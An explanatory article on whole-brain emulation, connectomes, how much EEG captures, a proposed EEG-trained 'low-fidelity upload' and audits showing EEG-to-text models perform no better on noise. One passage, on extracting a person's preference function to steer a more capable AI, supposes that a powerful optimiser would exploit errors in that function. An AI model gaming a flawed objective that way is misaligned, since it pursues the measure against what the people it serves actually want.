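# Whole-brain emulation from EEG or connectomes, brain-computer interfaces, and their dependence on AI

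## What are brain emulations, connectomes and brain-computer interfaces?

A whole-brain emulation is a proposed computer model that would reproduce a brain's components and their causal interactions, so that the model behaves as the brain does and for the same reasons. Most proposals start from a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that records from or stimulates the nervous system and links it to a computer, for instance so that a paralysed person can move a cursor.

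Biologists have complete connectomes of a roundworm and a fruit fly, and some people with paralysis have implanted BCIs, but nobody has faithfully emulated the brain of any animal. Maximilian Schons, a physician who led a 2025 survey of the field, writes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that no existing brain model is fully biologically accurate.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and, if their combined effect is strong enough, fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs along the cell's output fibre, the axon. The axon ends at synapses, junctions with a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). There the spike usually releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Neurons carry much of their information in the timing and frequency of their spikes.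 In 1928 the physiologist Edgar Adrian reported that a sensory nerve fibre signals a stronger stimulus by firing more often.

Slower processes run alongside the spikes. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin change how whole populations of neurons respond. Synapses also strengthen or weaken with use, and neurons grow new connections and prune old ones, changes known as plasticity. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that the timescales of these processes span twelve orders of magnitude or more, from electrical events within milliseconds to physical changes over decades. A model with fixed connections would therefore capture a brain at one moment but could not learn as the brain does.

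The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, with about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex and 69 billion in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) traced the total to a study of four men's brains, which shows only that the average lies between about 73 and 99 billion. A later study used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and supports a range of 61 to 73 billion, so the two ranges meet only at about 73 billion. Estimates for synapses run from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The best-measured part is the neocortex, the large outer sheet of the brain, with about 164 trillion, give or take 17 per cent. Whether the neuron count is 70 or 90 billion does not affect the questions about emulation, but anyone who wants to copy a particular brain has to deal with well over a hundred trillion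 connections.

### Wiring and activity

Neuroscientists distinguish a brain's structure (which cells connect to which, and where) from its function (what those cells do over time). They measure the two with different methods, and mostly at different times in the animal's life.

Researchers map a brain's structure by scanning dead tissue, in a procedure that destroys the brain. They fix the brain chemically, slice it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its errors.

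Researchers study a brain's function by recording its activity while it is alive. They insert electrodes into the brain, or engineer neurons to light up when active and watch them through a microscope. They can also use electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp pick up the summed activity of millions of cells. None of these methods has yet captured every spike in a whole brain, even a small one.

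A scan of a brain's wiring does not replace electrical recordings of its neurons. Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, but digital worms still move in a limited and often inaccurate way. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) noted in *Whole Brain Emulation* that researchers still lacked detailed electrical measurements of the worm's neurons, probably because the cells are so small. An electron micrograph shows that one neuron contacts another, but little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly and how fast the second will respond.

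Recordings have the opposite weakness, because they show neurons' activity but not how the neurons affect one another. If two neurons fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third, unrecorded neuron may be driving both. Experimenters can sometimes find out by switching chosen neurons on or off and watching what changes, but they can't do this cell by cell in a living human. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, modellers need some recordings to set the values that the wiring leaves open, and others, held back from that step, to check the finished model. Ideally the scan and the recording come from the same individual, but such pairs are exceptionally rare.

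### Emulation against simulation

Both words describe a model that imitates something. The difference is in what has to match.

Sandberg and Bostrom define simulation and emulation formally. A system has an internal state $x$ that changes under inputs $I$ according to a rule, $x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$, and it produces outputs $O(t) = g(x(t))$. A model with its own state $X$, rule $F$ and output function $G$ *simulates* the system if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It *emulates* the system if $F$ is also the same rule as $f$, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so that the model reaches those outputs by the same internal steps.

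Taken strictly, the definition would rule out emulating brains. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences between the model and the original grow until the two behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulated person would then do something the original might have done, though not exactly what the original goes on to do.

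Zanichelli and colleagues adopt this distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. Such a model can convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none. This is because a great many different brains could have written the same diary, so the text doesn't contain enough information to identify the one that did.

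The same goes for large language models in general, which reproduce a good deal of human output without the brain's architecture. Schons has been inconsistent about whether to call them brain simulations. In his guide he calls them widely successful ones, and in May 2026 he told the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle, that they are brain simulators "in a sense". Yet in *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay for Asimov Press, he does not call them simulations because their architecture differs from the brain's, much as an aeroplane's differs from a bird's. By the definition above, a system with a different architecture can still be a simulation, but it cannot be an emulation, and Schons is consistent on the second point.

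The definition leaves open how detailed the internal match must be. Emulating an old computer doesn't require modelling the electrons in its circuits, because the logic operations don't depend on such detail. Sandberg and Bostrom call this independence scale separation, and they concede that brain emulation is infeasible unless the brain has it too, at some level between atoms and behaviour. They list eleven candidate levels, from abstract "modules" of thought down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll of the experts they had gathered, most placed the necessary level between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the concentrations of chemicals inside each cell. The group was small and had an interest in the subject, and Zanichelli and colleagues still list the question as unresolved seventeen years later.

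In practice, models fall along a scale. Schons's working standard for a faithful emulation requires a verified wiring diagram of all neurons, varied cell types (including non-neuronal cells), connections that grow and disappear, neurons modelled in several compartments, interacting neuromodulators, millisecond timing and a virtual body. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole" only if it includes at least 90 per cent of the brain's neurons. They treat accuracy separately, since a model may have the right kinds of parts and still predict the brain badly.

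### Four products that people confuse

Talk of "uploading", "digital twins" and "mind reading" runs together four things that need very different data.

**A copy of a person** is an emulation of one individual's brain that keeps most of that individual's memories and skills. Making one would require a scan of the brain down to the synapses and enough knowledge of how each part works to run the emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom mention back-up copies of people and an economy in which minds can be duplicated as possible uses. They leave aside whether the copy would be conscious or the same person.

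**A generic brain model** behaves like a human or mouse brain, but not like any particular individual's. Modellers can build it from data pooled across many individuals, such as the typical number of cells of each type and odds that two types connect. Researchers could use it for experiments on disease or for a first screening of drugs.

**An imitation of behaviour or signals** reproduces the output of a person or brain but need not work the same way inside. The diary-trained language model is one example. Another is the activity-trained model, a neural network that learns from recorded brain activity to predict further activity. Wang and colleagues, whose work Zanichelli and colleagues review, trained one on 900 minutes of recordings from mice watching films, and it could then predict how neurons in the visual cortex would respond to new films. Imitations need many examples of the output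 they reproduce, whether text or neural signals, and can substitute for the original in situations similar to those in the examples.

**A decoder** turns recorded neural signals into one kind of output, such as an intended movement, a word or an image. It needs recordings paired with what the person was trying to do, say or see at the time. Its main use is to restore movement or communication to people who have lost them. Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes, and people with paralysis have used it to control a cursor for hours a day. Its software doesn't need a model of the user's memories or character, and doesn't contain one.

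The term "digital twin" adds to the confusion because it is used for different things. Neuroscientists often use it for a model trained on brain activity. A team around Jianfeng Feng at Fudan University in Shanghai gave the name "Digital Twin Brain" to a simulation with 86 billion model neurons that draws on an MRI scan of Feng's own head. The scan divided the brain into blocks 3 millimetres on a side, and the team used it to estimate how densely neurons fill each block and how likely two blocks are to be connected. The team had to guess the individual synapses, so the result is much closer to a generic brain model with Feng's rough proportions than to a copy of him.

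Copies and imitations are harder to tell apart. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a personalised Turing test, in which people who know the original person well try to tell that person's answers from the model's. A good enough imitation could also pass, at least while the questions stayed close to its training data. Telling a copy from an imitation requires looking inside the model and comparing it with the brain, or testing it in situations that its training data did not cover.

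### From the 2008 roadmap to the 2025 report

Sandberg and Bostrom, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to turn running a mind on a computer, long a subject of science fiction, into an engineering problem. Their roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop in May 2007 with specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. It lists three capabilities that an emulation would require: *scanning* a brain in enough detail, *interpreting* the images as a list of cells, synapses and their properties, and *simulating* the resulting model along with a body and surroundings. The milestones start with a simple organism such as *C. elegans* and progress through insects or snails, then small and large mammals, to a human.

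Whole-brain emulation rests on the disputed hypothesis that people can emulate a brain without understanding how it thinks. On this view, they need only a complete inventory of its parts and knowledge of how each part responds to its neighbours from one moment to the next. Intelligence would emerge from the running model even if its builders couldn't explain it. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves qualify this, because builders would need some theory to know which details to measure.

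The organisation Carboncopies later gathered a group to update the roadmap. The fullest reassessment so far, by Zanichelli and colleagues, covers the roundworm, larval zebrafish, fruit fly, mouse and human. Like the roadmap, it names three capabilities, but it divides the work differently: *record* the activity of a living brain, *map* its wiring, and *model* the two together, with a body attached. In 2008, a good scan was supposed to provide information about function as well, though the roadmap listed whether it could as an uncertainty. By 2025, recording had become a separate task. Zanichelli and colleagues see no prospect of recording every cell in large brains, so the plan there is still to infer function from structure, by learning how the two are related in small animals and applying this to brains that can only be mapped. Their survey leaves out ethics, consciousness and whether a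 personality would survive the process, and it gives EEG little room because the method cannot resolve single neurons.

AI has become more central to the subject since 2008, when it appeared mainly as a rival technology that might overtake emulation. AI software now does much of the work of tracing neurons, and some researchers hope that emulations could lead to AI systems that are built more like us and so are easier to align with human values. Schons writes that this hope first drew him to the field, but that the speed of AI development has made him less sure of it.

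Several questions remain about brain data and AI. How much of a brain do EEG and implanted electrodes capture? A "low-fidelity upload" is a model of a person learned from such coarse signals, without a scan of the synapses. Could it be more than an imitation? How far has connectome mapping come, and can anyone turn a map into a working brain? How much do brain-computer interfaces depend on deep learning, and what else limits them? If the data will always have gaps, would filling them require an AI that is already dangerous, either because it passes a developer's published threshold for severe harm or can do general research at human level? Could brain data itself be a competitive way to build advanced AI? Why do experts who look at the same evidence give dates for a human emulation that are decades apart?

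## How much of a brain do EEG and other recordings capture?

A scalp EEG picks up only part of the brain's electrical activity, and spikes are almost entirely missing from it.

### How neurons produce an EEG

Hallez, Vanrumste and colleagues (2007) explain in *Review on solving the forward problem in EEG source analysis* that the EEG signal begins just after a spike arrives at a synapse. The neurotransmitter lets positive ions into the receiving neuron from the fluid outside it. If the synapse is far out on one of the neuron's dendrites (its input branches), the fluid there loses positive charge, while the fluid around the cell body gains some. Current then flows through the fluid from the cell body toward the synapse. From a distance, the neuron looks like a dipole, a source of current paired with a sink.

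A single neuron's dipole is far too weak to register at the scalp. The electrodes pick up a signal only when a large group of neurons is active together and their dipoles point the same way. This favours the pyramidal cells of the cortex, whose long dendrites run parallel to one another and at right angles to the cortical surface. Where neurons point in different directions, their fields can cancel out, even if the cells are very active.

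Spikes contribute little to an EEG because they are so short. A spike reaches 70 to 110 millivolts but is over within about 2 milliseconds, and neighbouring neurons rarely fire at exactly the same instant. The voltage changes at synapses are only 0.1 to 10 millivolts, but they last 10 to 20 milliseconds, long enough to overlap and add up. An EEG therefore reflects mostly the input pyramidal cells receive and hardly any of their output.

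The skull and scalp then blur the result. Zanichelli and colleagues put the resolution at a centimetre or more, and signals from deep structures fade before they reach the surface. Electrodes inside the brain pick up voltages about ten times as large, according to *Finding synchrony in the desynchronized EEG*. Blinks and eye movements can swamp the brain's signal with voltages 10 to 100 times as large. EEG's strengths are speed and convenience. It takes 250 to over 1,000 samples a second, can run for days, and uses equipment that costs $20,000 to $200,000, whereas a top MRI scanner can cost over $10 million.

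### Why the sources remain ambiguous

If someone knew every current in the brain, physics would give the voltage at every electrode. *From EEG Source Localization to Brain Network Analysis* writes this "forward problem" as

$$V = LJ + \varepsilon$$

where $V$ holds the voltages at the electrodes and $J$ the unknown currents at a set of candidate locations in the brain. The matrix $L$ specifies how strongly a current at each location affects each electrode, given the shape and conductivity of the head, and $\varepsilon$ covers noise and errors in the model. The inverse problem is to work back from $V$ to $J$.

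Working out the currents in the brain from an EEG recording has no unique solution. With 64 electrodes and 10,000 candidate locations, there are 64 equations for 10,000 unknowns at any one moment. At least 9,936 independent patterns of current therefore have no effect on any electrode, and adding any of them to one solution gives another that fits equally well.

Adding electrodes helps only up to a point. Beyond about 128, more electrodes barely change the estimated sources, according to *Personalized tDCS for Focal Epilepsy*. Electrodes are about 1.5 centimetres from the cortex, while two dipoles may be only half a centimetre apart. *The Application of Electro- and Magneto-Encephalography in Tinnitus Research* notes that at that distance, two close dipoles pointing the same way look like one. Even perfect coverage of the scalp would not uniquely identify the sources, because infinitely many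 arrangements of current inside the head can produce exactly the same voltages outside it, a result reviewed in *Bioelectromagnetism in Human Brain Research*. A little noise in the recording can also move the estimated sources a long way.

Researchers get a single answer by adding a prior, an assumption that doesn't come from the recording itself. They may assume, for instance, that only a few small spots are active. This is reasonable, and works well enough to be useful, for the brain's first response to a sound or for the abnormal discharges between epileptic seizures. *Forward–Inverse Interplay in FEM-Based EEG Source Imaging* (2026) tested several combinations of source model and solving method, and found that a model suited to a single point-like source did well with a method based on the assumption of one such source. A method's success thus depends on how well its assumption fits the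 case. Nobody has a comparably simple assumption about where a person's memories are.

### Resolution against coverage

Other methods avoid some of these problems but have others. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields of the same currents that produce the EEG. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen, which changes after neurons have been active. Surgeons can place electrodes directly on the cortex (electrocorticography) or push fine ones into it. Calcium imaging, the most common way to make neurons light up, uses a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens after a spike. Most of the figures in this table come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

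| Method | Finest detail | Speed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | About 1 cm or more; millions of neurons | 250 to over 1,000 samples a second | Mainly the outer cortex |
| MEG | Large groups of neurons | Milliseconds | Mainly the cortex; weaker for deep sources |
| fMRI | Usually a few millimetres; at 1 mm, tens of thousands of neurons | About 10 seconds for the signal to rise and fall | Whole brain |
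| Electrodes on the cortex | Groups of neurons near each electrode | Milliseconds | The patch under the electrodes |
| Electrodes in the cortex | Single neurons and single spikes | 10,000 to 50,000 samples a second | Usually dozens to a few thousand neurons |
| Calcium imaging | Single neurons, but often not single spikes | Typically 1 to 30 images a second | Up to about a million neurons in mice; not usable in people |

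No method that covers a whole human brain can distinguish individual neurons, and the methods that can distinguish them record very few. fMRI, which covers the whole brain, is also so slow that more than 20 spoken words can affect a single image. Researchers used Neuropixels, thin silicon probes with hundreds of recording sites, on eight patients during brain surgery. They recorded for 10 to 20 minutes at a time and isolated 596 neurons in total, with at most about 100 at once, which is about a billionth of the neurons in a human brain.

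Recordings come closer to completeness in small animals. The web edition of the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues counts a recording as whole-brain if it covers at least 95 per cent of the neurons and of the brain's volume at single-cell resolution, while the full text uses 90 per cent. No recording of any animal has reached either threshold. Recordings of the larval zebrafish, which is transparent and has about 100,000 neurons, come nearest, at around 80 per cent of the brain. Google's *Our new research into zebrafish brains could help us predict brain activity* (2025) describes one such recording, which captured 70,000 neurons while the fish responded to changing light and water currents in virtual reality. Recordings of the roundworm *C. elegans* cover about half of the neurons. In mice, calcium imaging has recorded about a million neurons of the cortex, out of some 70 million in the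 brain.

These percentages overstate how much the recordings capture. The glow of a widely used calcium indicator takes about 150 milliseconds to fall by half, so the signals from spikes in quick succession overlap, and the million-neuron recordings do not resolve single spikes. Newer voltage indicators do show single spikes, and researchers have used them on tens of thousands of neurons in larval zebrafish, though only briefly. Most recordings last minutes or hours, often with the animal's head held still. They also miss nearly all of the neuromodulators.

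Recording a larger brain takes more than additional equipment. Tissue scatters light, which limits cell-by-cell imaging to the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain. Electrode counts are growing, but electrodes only detect spikes from nearby cells, and Zanichelli and colleagues argue that covering a human brain would require an impracticable number of implants and damage too much tissue. They therefore consider a complete recording of a human brain "permanently" out of reach. "Permanently" is a strong word for a forecast about technology, though the obstacles they describe are physical and do not depend on funding.

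### An information budget

A rough calculation shows how far an EEG is from a synapse-by-synapse description of a brain. It is arithmetic on assumed values, not a measurement. Claude Shannon's formula for a noisy channel gives the most information it can carry, in bits per second:

$$C = B \log_2(1 + \mathrm{SNR})$$

$B$ is the bandwidth in hertz and SNR is the ratio of signal power to noise power. If a recording uses 64 electrodes, each with a bandwidth of 50 Hz and an SNR of 10, each electrode yields at most $50 \times \log_2 11 \approx 173$ bits a second, and all 64 together yield at most about 11,000. Over a year of uninterrupted recording, that comes to about $3.5 \times 10^{11}$ bits.

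In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) estimated how precisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. Using electron microscope images of rat hippocampus, they compared the sizes of synapses that the same axon had made on the same dendrite. Such synapses share the same history of activity, so any difference in their size measures the brain's imprecision. They estimated that each synapse can store at least 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths.

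If rat hippocampus is a fair guide, the strengths of $1.7 \times 10^{14}$ synapses amount to about $8 \times 10^{14}$ bits, or some 2,300 years of EEG. That number of synapses is slightly more than the estimate for the human neocortex, which leaves out the rest of the brain. A full description would also have to list which neuron each synapse contacts. Choosing one of $n$ items takes $\log_2 n$ bits, a rule that *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* applies to a synapse's possible targets. For 86 billion neurons, that is about 36 bits per synapse, which raises the total to roughly 20,000 years of EEG. This figure is too high, because most neurons can't physically reach most others. If each synapse had a million possible targets, 20 bits would be enough and the total would be about 12,000 years.

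Better equipment would not change this estimate much. Doubling the number of independent channels would halve the time, but raising the signal-to-noise ratio a hundredfold would shorten it by less than a factor of three, because the ratio enters the calculation through a logarithm.

The calculation also errs in both directions. It treats the 64 channels as independent, but neighbouring electrodes pick up many of the same currents, so the true rate is lower than 11,000 bits a second. *Frequency Dependence of Signal Power and Spatial Reach* found that even inside the brain, slow signals can spread a millimetre or more beyond the neurons that produce them, so that two electrodes record related voltages from one group of cells. On the other hand, a model of a person's brain would not have to be learned from nothing. People's brains share the same regions, cell types and many rules of connection,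 and a model that already contained these would need data only on how one person differs.

### How compressible are the differences between people?

That difference may be quite small. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* that, given a computer model of an average human brain, turning it into a particular person would take far fewer bits than the average model itself. If so, one detailed scan might serve as a template for everybody, with coarser data supplying each person's differences.

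His best evidence comes from tests of memory. In 1986 Thomas Landauer measured how much people retained from reading and from looking at pictures, and extrapolated that they would gain a net 1.4 billion bits or so over 70 years. That is less than 200 megabytes, about half a million times less than the figure for synaptic strengths above. Gwern adds that people's DNA differs so little that, given a reference genome, one person's differences fit into about 125 megabytes, and possibly much less. He also quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who observed that the brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses but a life lasts only about $10^9$ seconds. Hinton inferred that much of our learning must come from raw perception. Gwern reasons that since people perceive much the same world, much of what they learn from it should be the same too.

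Landauer's estimate is much smaller, at 1.4 billion bits, which EEG could record in about 35 hours at 11,000 bits a second. His estimate is probably too low, because it is based on recall and recognition and leaves out skills such as playing the violin. But even if it were a thousand times too low, four years of recording would have the capacity. The quantity of data may therefore not be the main obstacle.

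The genetic evidence is weaker. Twin studies attribute on average about half of variation in measured human traits to genes, but a trait such as extraversion is a score on a scale, and many people get the same score. Identical twins have almost the same genome but different memories. Genes don't fully determine the wiring either. *Wiring variations that enable and constrain neural computation in a sensory microcircuit* cites studies in which the same identifiable neuron made different connections in genetically identical animals, and even on the left and right sides of one animal. This doesn't refute Gwern, since some of the variation may be noise that a copy could safely replace with other noise, but identifying the noise would require a good understanding of how the circuit works.

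The more serious difficulty is that even a short description may be hard to measure. The billion bits that make one person different could be spread across trillions of synapses, and someone might have to examine a great many of them to find that description. Shannon's formula also gives the limit for a message encoded to suit the channel, and the brain does not encode memories to suit electrodes on the scalp. Most of the 11,000 bits a second would concern the rhythms of waking and sleep, the reaction to whatever the person is looking at, and a good deal of muscle activity. Gwern's argument makes it plausible that a person's differences would fit into a small file, but not that an EEG could supply its contents. The argument also depends on a model of an average human brain, which nobody has yet built.

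### Why activity does not determine the circuit

Perfect recordings of single neurons would leave a related problem. Imagine a neuron whose activity $y$ depends on two inputs, $a$ and $b$, through synapses of strength $w_1$ and $w_2$:

$$y = w_1 a + w_2 b$$

If $a$ and $b$ always fire together and equally strongly, the recording determines only the sum of their connection strengths. Strengths of 3 and 1 fit as well as 2 and 2, and a longer recording of the same behaviour won't distinguish them. The two circuits will behave differently only when $a$ fires without $b$ or an experimenter silences one of the inputs.

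Real circuits have many more unknowns than this, and neuroscientists call the problem parameter degeneracy. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a model from the Allen Institute. In 2020, Billeh and colleagues modelled a small column of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. They adjusted the connections until the firing matched recordings from live mice, and independent experiments later confirmed some of the model's predictions. But in 2023, Rimehaug and colleagues found that the model did not match a different measurement, the pattern of electrical currents in the tissue. To improve the match, they had to change connection strengths and add feedback. The original wiring had produced realistic firing rates even though it was wrong, and the model's builders knew far more about the tissue than any EEG could reveal.

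The same equation applies to a memory that the person never recalls during the recording. Suppose that $b$ is active only when someone remembers the name of a childhood teacher. If the name never comes to mind, $b$ stays at zero, so $w_2$ drops out of the equation and any value of $w_2$ fits the data. In a brain, the synapses that store the name probably take part in other activity too, but that activity would be compatible with many other names. A scan of the synapses could at least show that the connection exists, even if the person had not used it recently.

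Gwern argues that if a permanently forgotten event still matters, it will show in its effects, as when childhood abuse leaves an adult unable to form relationships, and that a copy needs only those effects. This is a fair point about lasting dispositions, but it doesn't apply to the teacher's name, which the person can recall but hasn't. Researchers could prompt the person to recall it while recording, but only if they knew to ask.

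## Could a model trained on EEG reproduce a person?

An EEG can't identify a person's synapses, but a network trained on enough EEG data might still learn to respond as the person would. In the blog post *Possibilities for low-fidelity mind uploading*, the pseudonymous Cosmic Echo develops this idea quantitatively and credits John David Pressman, who writes about language models, as the inspiration.

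### The proposal and its arithmetic

The author starts from a study in which a deep network recognised imagined speech from EEG with 60 per cent accuracy, using 1,000 examples from each of 22 people. (That figure means little without the number of possible answers, which the post leaves out.) Language models became more reliable as developers gave them more data, and the author expects the same of EEG. Labelled examples of imagined speech are slow to collect, however, so the plan relies on unlabelled recordings:

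1. Some 10,000 people wear EEG caps while they go about their daily lives.
2. Software compresses each short stretch of signal into a token, the unit that in a language model stands for a word or part of one.
3. A network learns to predict the next token from the earlier ones. After training, it can run on its own predictions and generate new EEG indefinitely.
4. Other software turns text into EEG for the network to react to, and turns the network's EEG back into text, so that people can talk to it.

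The author accepts that the result might lack detail and coherence but still calls it a working upload, because EEG may contain much of the information that makes up conscious experience. But a network trained on 10,000 people would learn how human EEGs behave in general. To reproduce one person, it would need further training on that person's recordings, and the post doesn't describe this step.

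The estimate of how much data the plan needs contains an error. The author takes as a benchmark Llama-70b, a language model that Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens. A larger network might manage with 1.5 trillion, and going over the same recordings 15 times would, according to the post, reduce the requirement to 120 billion. (Dividing 1.5 trillion by 15 gives 100 billion, a minor slip.) At 3 tokens a second, the post puts the total at 84 million hours of EEG. But

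$$\frac{120 \times 10^9\ \text{tokens}}{3\ \text{tokens per second} \times 3600\ \text{seconds per hour}} \approx 11\ \text{million hours}$$

A rate of about 0.4 tokens a second would give the higher figure. The example of 10,000 people for 500 days also fits the higher figure, since wearing the caps for 16 waking hours a day would produce 80 million hours of recordings. This table shows how much the answer depends on the token rate, assuming 120 billion tokens and 10,000 people.

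| Tokens per second | Hours of EEG | Days of recording per person, at 16 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 83 million | 521 |
| 1 | 33 million | 208 |
| 3 | 11 million | 69 |
| 10 | 3.3 million | 21 |

On its own assumptions, the plan would cost less than a seventh of what its author thought, but those assumptions are weak. The author chose 3 to 10 tokens a second as the rough pace of human brain activity, but a brain doesn't produce tokens, and the right number would depend on how the software compressed the signal. The post also gives no evidence that 15 passes over the same EEG would train a network nearly as well as fresh data. The author suggests that fewer tokens might be enough because an EEG token might contain far more information than a text token. It could contain more bits, but few of them would concern the person's thoughts.

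Even 11 million hours is far more than anyone has used. *Systematic review of self-supervised foundation models for brain network representation using electroencephalography* (2026) lists 5,656 hours for Neuro-GPT, a model trained on hospital recordings, so the plan would need nearly 2,000 times as much data.

### Would the result be the person?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in reply to a similar proposal that people want brain emulation for two reasons. One is survival, since an emulation would have the original's memories and hopes. The other is safety, since an emulation of a trustworthy person would have that person's motives. A model trained on recordings would provide little of either.

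The example of the teacher's name illustrates his objection about memory. His objection about motives is that what people want depends heavily on pain, hunger, hormones and the state of their blood vessels. The brain handles much of this in deep or hidden areas such as the insular cortex and the brainstem, where EEG is weakest, and some of it happens in the spinal cord. The recordings would miss most of the inputs, outputs and processing in between.

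A network might learn to fill these gaps, and Byrnes grants that this is not unreasonable. GPT-3, an early large language model, arguably learned something about how people think from text alone. But he regards this as imitation, and the safety argument for an imitation is weaker, because the imitation may behave differently from the person in situations unlike its training data.

He also questions whether anyone would bother to collect the data. If deep networks can scale to AGI, engineers can train them on about 100,000 years of YouTube video, and EEG data is expensive and scarce by comparison. If deep networks are the wrong kind of algorithm for AGI, training them to predict EEG as well won't change that.

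Proponents can answer that photographs and interviews could bring more memories into the recordings, though not all of them. On cost, they can say that an hour of EEG might be worth more than an hour of video because it reflects part of what happens between a person's input and output. A Cosmic Echo suggests training on EEG together with speech, keystrokes or screen recordings, so that each kind of data helps the model learn the others. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but supporting it would require showing that adding EEG improves the model more than spending the same money on more text or video.

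Another answer is to copy only part of the person. In a 2023 online discussion, one participant suggested training a network to predict the next MEG reading, then extracting only the person's preferences, as a function that scores outcomes by how much the person would like them. A separate, more capable AI would then pursue outcomes with high scores. Others were interested in such "low-resolution uploads" as workers that could do AI safety research. The argument about cost doesn't apply to the preference function, since a developer who already had AGI might still want to know what to aim it at. Its proponent conceded that there was too little public MEG data to train a network the size of even a fairly small language model. A second participant objected that people don't have such well-defined preferences, so a powerful optimiser would exploit errors in the function. The idea also depends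 entirely on measuring motives, where Byrnes's point about the body applies most strongly.

### EEG foundation models

EEG foundation models are the closest existing models to the proposed network. Developers first train such a model on a lot of unlabelled EEG, then adapt it to a task such as detecting abnormal recordings or sleep stages. These models are small. BIOT has 3.3 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and BENDR has 157 million, while the language model Llama-70b has 70 billion.

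*Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison by number of models. It tested 30 foundation models against 25 models trained only for the task in question, on 57 tasks from 23 public datasets. The foundation models did better on most tasks. With the design of a model held fixed, results kept improving as it was trained on more unlabelled EEG, which is encouraging for the upload plan. Across existing models, however, those with more parameters were not consistently better.

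Other benchmarks are less favourable. *EEG-FM-Audit* (2026) found that foundation models did better on large clinical datasets, but carefully tuned conventional models could match or beat them on small ones. *EEG-Bench* (Kastrati, Bürki and colleagues, 2025) compared models on 11 diagnostic tasks, including epilepsy and Parkinson's disease, and found that simpler models often remained competitive, particularly when the test recordings came from a different clinical setting. The systematic review, which covers models up to July 2025, concludes that none yet works robustly on new tasks without further training.

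The upload plan relies on error continuing to fall as data grows. Mauricio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding*, tested this with five models and four datasets. They fitted the formula

$$E = F + a\left(\frac{s_0}{s}\right)^{p} + b\left(\frac{n_0}{n}\right)^{q}$$

where $E$ is the model's error on people it has never seen, $s$ is the number of recorded segments per person and $n$ is the number of people. The constants $s_0$ and $n_0$ are the median values in the experiments, $a$ and $b$ set the size of each term, and the exponents $p$ and $q$ specify how quickly the error falls. $F$ is the floor, the error that would remain however much data researchers added.

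The formula predicted the results of larger training sets fairly well, but it doesn't show whether there is a floor. On the sleep data, the fits for two models have a floor of zero, while the fits for the other three have floors between 0.68 and 1.04. An extrapolation to millions of hours would depend heavily on which fit one chose.

Additional data also soon brought smaller gains on these tasks. For sleep staging, two to three hours of recordings from each of about 35 people gave more than 85 per cent of the achievable improvement. But a model can learn sleep stages from other people's recordings because the stages look broadly alike in everyone. Success at such tasks is not evidence that a network has learned what any one person thinks.

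### Feeding the models noise

The last step of the plan is to turn EEG into text, which several teams seemed to have achieved from 2022 onward. Their systems fed the output of an EEG-processing network into a pretrained language model such as BART. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024), Jo, Yang and colleagues checked how much of the text came from the brain by replacing the EEG with random numbers.

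They used ZuCo, a public set of recordings from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. They trained each model on either the EEG or random numbers, then tested it on either, giving four combinations. They also ran each test with and without "teacher forcing", which gives the model the correct previous word before it guesses the next one. Earlier studies had used teacher forcing in their tests, although a real user could never supply the correct words.

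With teacher forcing, 39.3 per cent of the words that the BART system produced from EEG matched the target text, compared with 39.7 per cent when the team trained and tested it on random numbers instead. Without teacher forcing, 13.7 per cent matched with EEG and 14.2 per cent with random numbers, and the word error rates were 108 and 111 per cent respectively. (The rate can exceed 100 per cent because it counts added words as errors.) Given the EEG of someone reading a lukewarm film review, the system produced text about a man elected to the US House of Representatives in 1946. On this dataset, the language model and its training sentences could account for essentially all of the output.

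Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the control with eight models and again could not distinguish EEG from noise on ZuCo. They suspected that the data was the problem, because EEG changes so much from day to day. So they recorded people with 128 electrodes over eight days while they read sentences and then silently recalled them, with each sentence repeated 4 or 16 times. The models had to predict a numerical representation of the sentence's meaning instead of generating text. Their predictions correlated with the true values at 0.09 to 0.17, compared with 0.01 to 0.07 for noise. EEG therefore contains some information about language, but not much. The similarity between two recordings depended mainly on whether they came from the same person and the same day, and only slightly on which sentence the person was recalling.

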